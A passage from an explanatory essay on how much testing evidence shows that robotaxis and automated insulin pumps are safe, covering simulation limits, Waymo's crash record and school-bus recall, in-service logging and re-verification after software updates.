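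The last row shows that someone who starts with enough confidence needs no testing at all. A company with a launch date has an incentive to be overconfident, so an outside assessor should choose the starting confidence before seeing any test results. This simple version applies only when testing produces no harmful events. After one such event, the worst prior would put the assessor's 70% on a rate of exactly zero, which the event has disproved. To allow for that case, she would have to specify more of her beliefs in advance.

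### What simulated miles can add

Simulation is more useful for testing situations that rarely arise on the road than for adding to a car's total mileage. Simulated and real miles should not be counted as equivalent. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a robotaxi once every 5,000 miles. The developer can simulate 3,000 such events and, if the car hits nobody, claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 leads to a collision, or less than one such collision per 5 million miles. Encountering 3,000 such events on real roads would take 15 million miles.

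That claim assumes the simulator is right about every one of these events. Suppose the developer repeats 60 of them on a test track with a dummy, and the real car avoids it each time, as the simulator predicted. By the same rule of 3, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 5% of cases. If the car hits someone in each of those cases, the limit becomes one collision in 100,000 miles instead of one in 5 million. Showing that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases would take 3,000 track tests, and simulation was meant to make that many unnecessary.

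Simulation alone therefore can't show that a failure rate is very low, but it is better at finding failures. A developer can simulate a million step-outs, pick the few hundred in which the car had the least room to spare, and repeat those on the track. Even if the simulator is imperfect, a simulated collision is worth acting on as long as engineers can reproduce its cause on the real vehicle.

### The operators' crash records

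Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If that reduction of about 92% is roughly right, it is a large benefit to pedestrians. Fleets of this size already provide far better data on injuries than RAND's hundred test cars could.

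The figure is a company's summary of its own record, and a ratio alone doesn't show how many crashes are behind it. If human drivers would have had 24 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 2, the ratio would be 12, but the data would be consistent with any true ratio from about 3 to 100. The ratio also depends on the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock raise the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles to allow for unreported injuries. For injuries in general, a ratio of 12 based on the lower rate would become 16 with the higher one, and a ratio of 12 based on the higher rate would become 9 with the lower one. A fair comparison also needs human drivers on the same streets at the same times of day.

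Automated cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare their death rate reliably with that of human drivers. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Government Technology. A fleet with the human death rate would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, so even that record would be weak evidence of a lower rate. The crash total also combines many software versions, streets and situations. A car can have an excellent average and still handle one uncommon situation badly, particularly if other people's caution prevents a crash.

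### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out and wait until the arm retracts. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the arm had retracted. Waymo found this through its own field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

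In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles whose software could make them drive past stopped school buses. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, and that Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November. Austin's school district complained that the updates were not working. It described a robotaxi that passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

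The update may not have fixed the problem. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB are examining an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar ones involving the district's buses. They have not yet determined the cause, so it is unclear whether the new software failed.

A shield could enforce "do not pass while the arm is out", which is a plain safety rule, but the developer would have to write it that way. A rule that only required the car to slow down near a school bus would have allowed the behaviour of 22 September, much as the red-light formula allowed a car to stop in the middle of a junction. Even a correct rule would not help if the perception software did not recognise the arm.

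Miles are a poor measure of exposure here, because a fleet that tests through the summer holidays could drive millions of them and meet hardly any stopped school buses. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, the developer needs 3,000 encounters, all handled correctly. If the old software had passed 1 bus in 50, then 150 correct encounters after a repair would show with the same confidence that the new software was better, but not that its rate was below 1 in 1,000.

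Two later recalls also concern particular situations. In May 2026, Waymo reported that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In July, it reported that its cars might drive at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A safety case should therefore list the situations in which a broken rule could kill someone and count encounters with each separately.

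### What to record in service

An illegal pass that injures nobody would not meet the injury or towing thresholds in the UN reporting rules, so the developer has to look for such events on its own initiative. For each intervention, the log should contain the proposed action, the action the shield allowed, the rule involved and the state estimate at that moment. From these, an engineer can tell whether the car failed to detect the stop arm or detected it but had the wrong rule.

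The log also needs to include every measurement that contradicts an assumption, such as a stop in which the brakes delivered less than 5 m/s². It also needs totals, such as the number of stops, because ten weak stops in a thousand is a much higher rate than ten in a million. Each entry should include the software version. Undetected events leave no entry, so random checks of recordings are still necessary.

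A large fleet makes these records informative very quickly. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers the 30,000 miles of the earlier test in about two and a half hours. If the safety case claims fewer than one break in 10,000 miles, the developer should expect no more than about 200 breaks a week. With a true average of 200, chance alone would rarely produce 250 or more in a week, so a count that high is good reason to investigate. The safety case should specify in advance how the developer will respond. For the school buses, the response might have been to keep the cars away from school routes at the start and end of the day until Waymo had shown that the repair worked.

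*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a way to connect such records to the safety case automatically. The method attaches a measurement to a claim and divides confidence in it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the remainder is uncertainty, so a claim with no evidence is entirely uncertain.

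Their example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956. In operation, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones in a frame. If two of the ten frames are violations, adding 8 successes and 2 failures to the earlier totals would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.59%, because there are far more test results than new ones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves some belief directly to disbelief. Confidence falls immediately after a violation and recovers slowly while the detector performs well.

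This makes a reasonable alarm, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability. A belief of 0.9 after several penalties doesn't mean the claim has a 90% chance of being true, and an assessor can't combine it with the 95% bounds above. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although the same cones may appear in all of them. Herd and Heinemann have shown it only in simulation, where the true number of cones is known. A developer could use the method to decide when to investigate, while keeping the plain counts as the evidence for approval.

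### Which changes reopen the proof

Most updates leave the theorem intact but make some of the other evidence out of date:

| Change | Does the theorem still apply? | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained base controller | Yes | Intervention rates, performance, and tests of what follows a broken assumption |
| New perception software or glucose sensor | Yes, if errors stay within the assumed bounds | Error measurements in every condition |
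| New brake pads or tyres | Yes, if braking is at least as strong as assumed | Brake tests on the worst permitted surface |
| New processor | Yes | Timing analysis, code verification and fault injection |
| New city or patient group | Only if the environment model covers it | Measurements of road users or patients; a new proof if they fall outside the model |
| Changed rule, threshold or model | No | The proof, the search for conflicts between rules, and the tests that depend on them |

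The first row needs some care because a retrained controller can put the car in situations where assumptions fail more often, for example by driving faster on wet streets or closer to parked vans. The old count of assumption breaks per mile then no longer applies. A change control plan for a pump must account for the same effect, because a controller that gives larger doses after meals depends more heavily on the assumed strength of insulin.

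Small changes can also add up. Ten updates might each delay pedestrian detection by 5 milliseconds, too little to notice when comparing one version with the last. Together they use up 50 milliseconds of the half-second that the proof allows. The developer should compare each version with the proof's assumption as well as with the previous version.

Unplanned changes happen even during trials. In March 2019, the Control-IQ researchers found a software error that could wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours, or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They switched off automatic control for 33 patients for up to four weeks, until an update was ready. No patient was seriously harmed. The 56 patient-years in Brown and colleagues' results include time on the faulty software, time with automatic control switched off, and time on the corrected version. This makes the bound of 5 severe lows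 per 100 patient-years even weaker evidence about the version that patients later used.

Regular updates make this unavoidable for deaths, the rarest harm, because no version stays in service long enough to provide sufficient evidence of its own death rate. The software releases in Waymo's school-bus recall spanned 11 weeks. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would cover 22 million miles in that time. Even if no one died, that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the human rate.

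The developer has to reuse some of the older evidence, and needs a reason to think that the new version is no worse. One good test is to run both versions on the same recorded and simulated situations and examine every case where the new one leaves less room or breaks an assumption more often. A hundred cars with safety drivers, each driving 100 miles a day, can then repeat the 30,000-mile test in three days before the update reaches the rest of the fleet.
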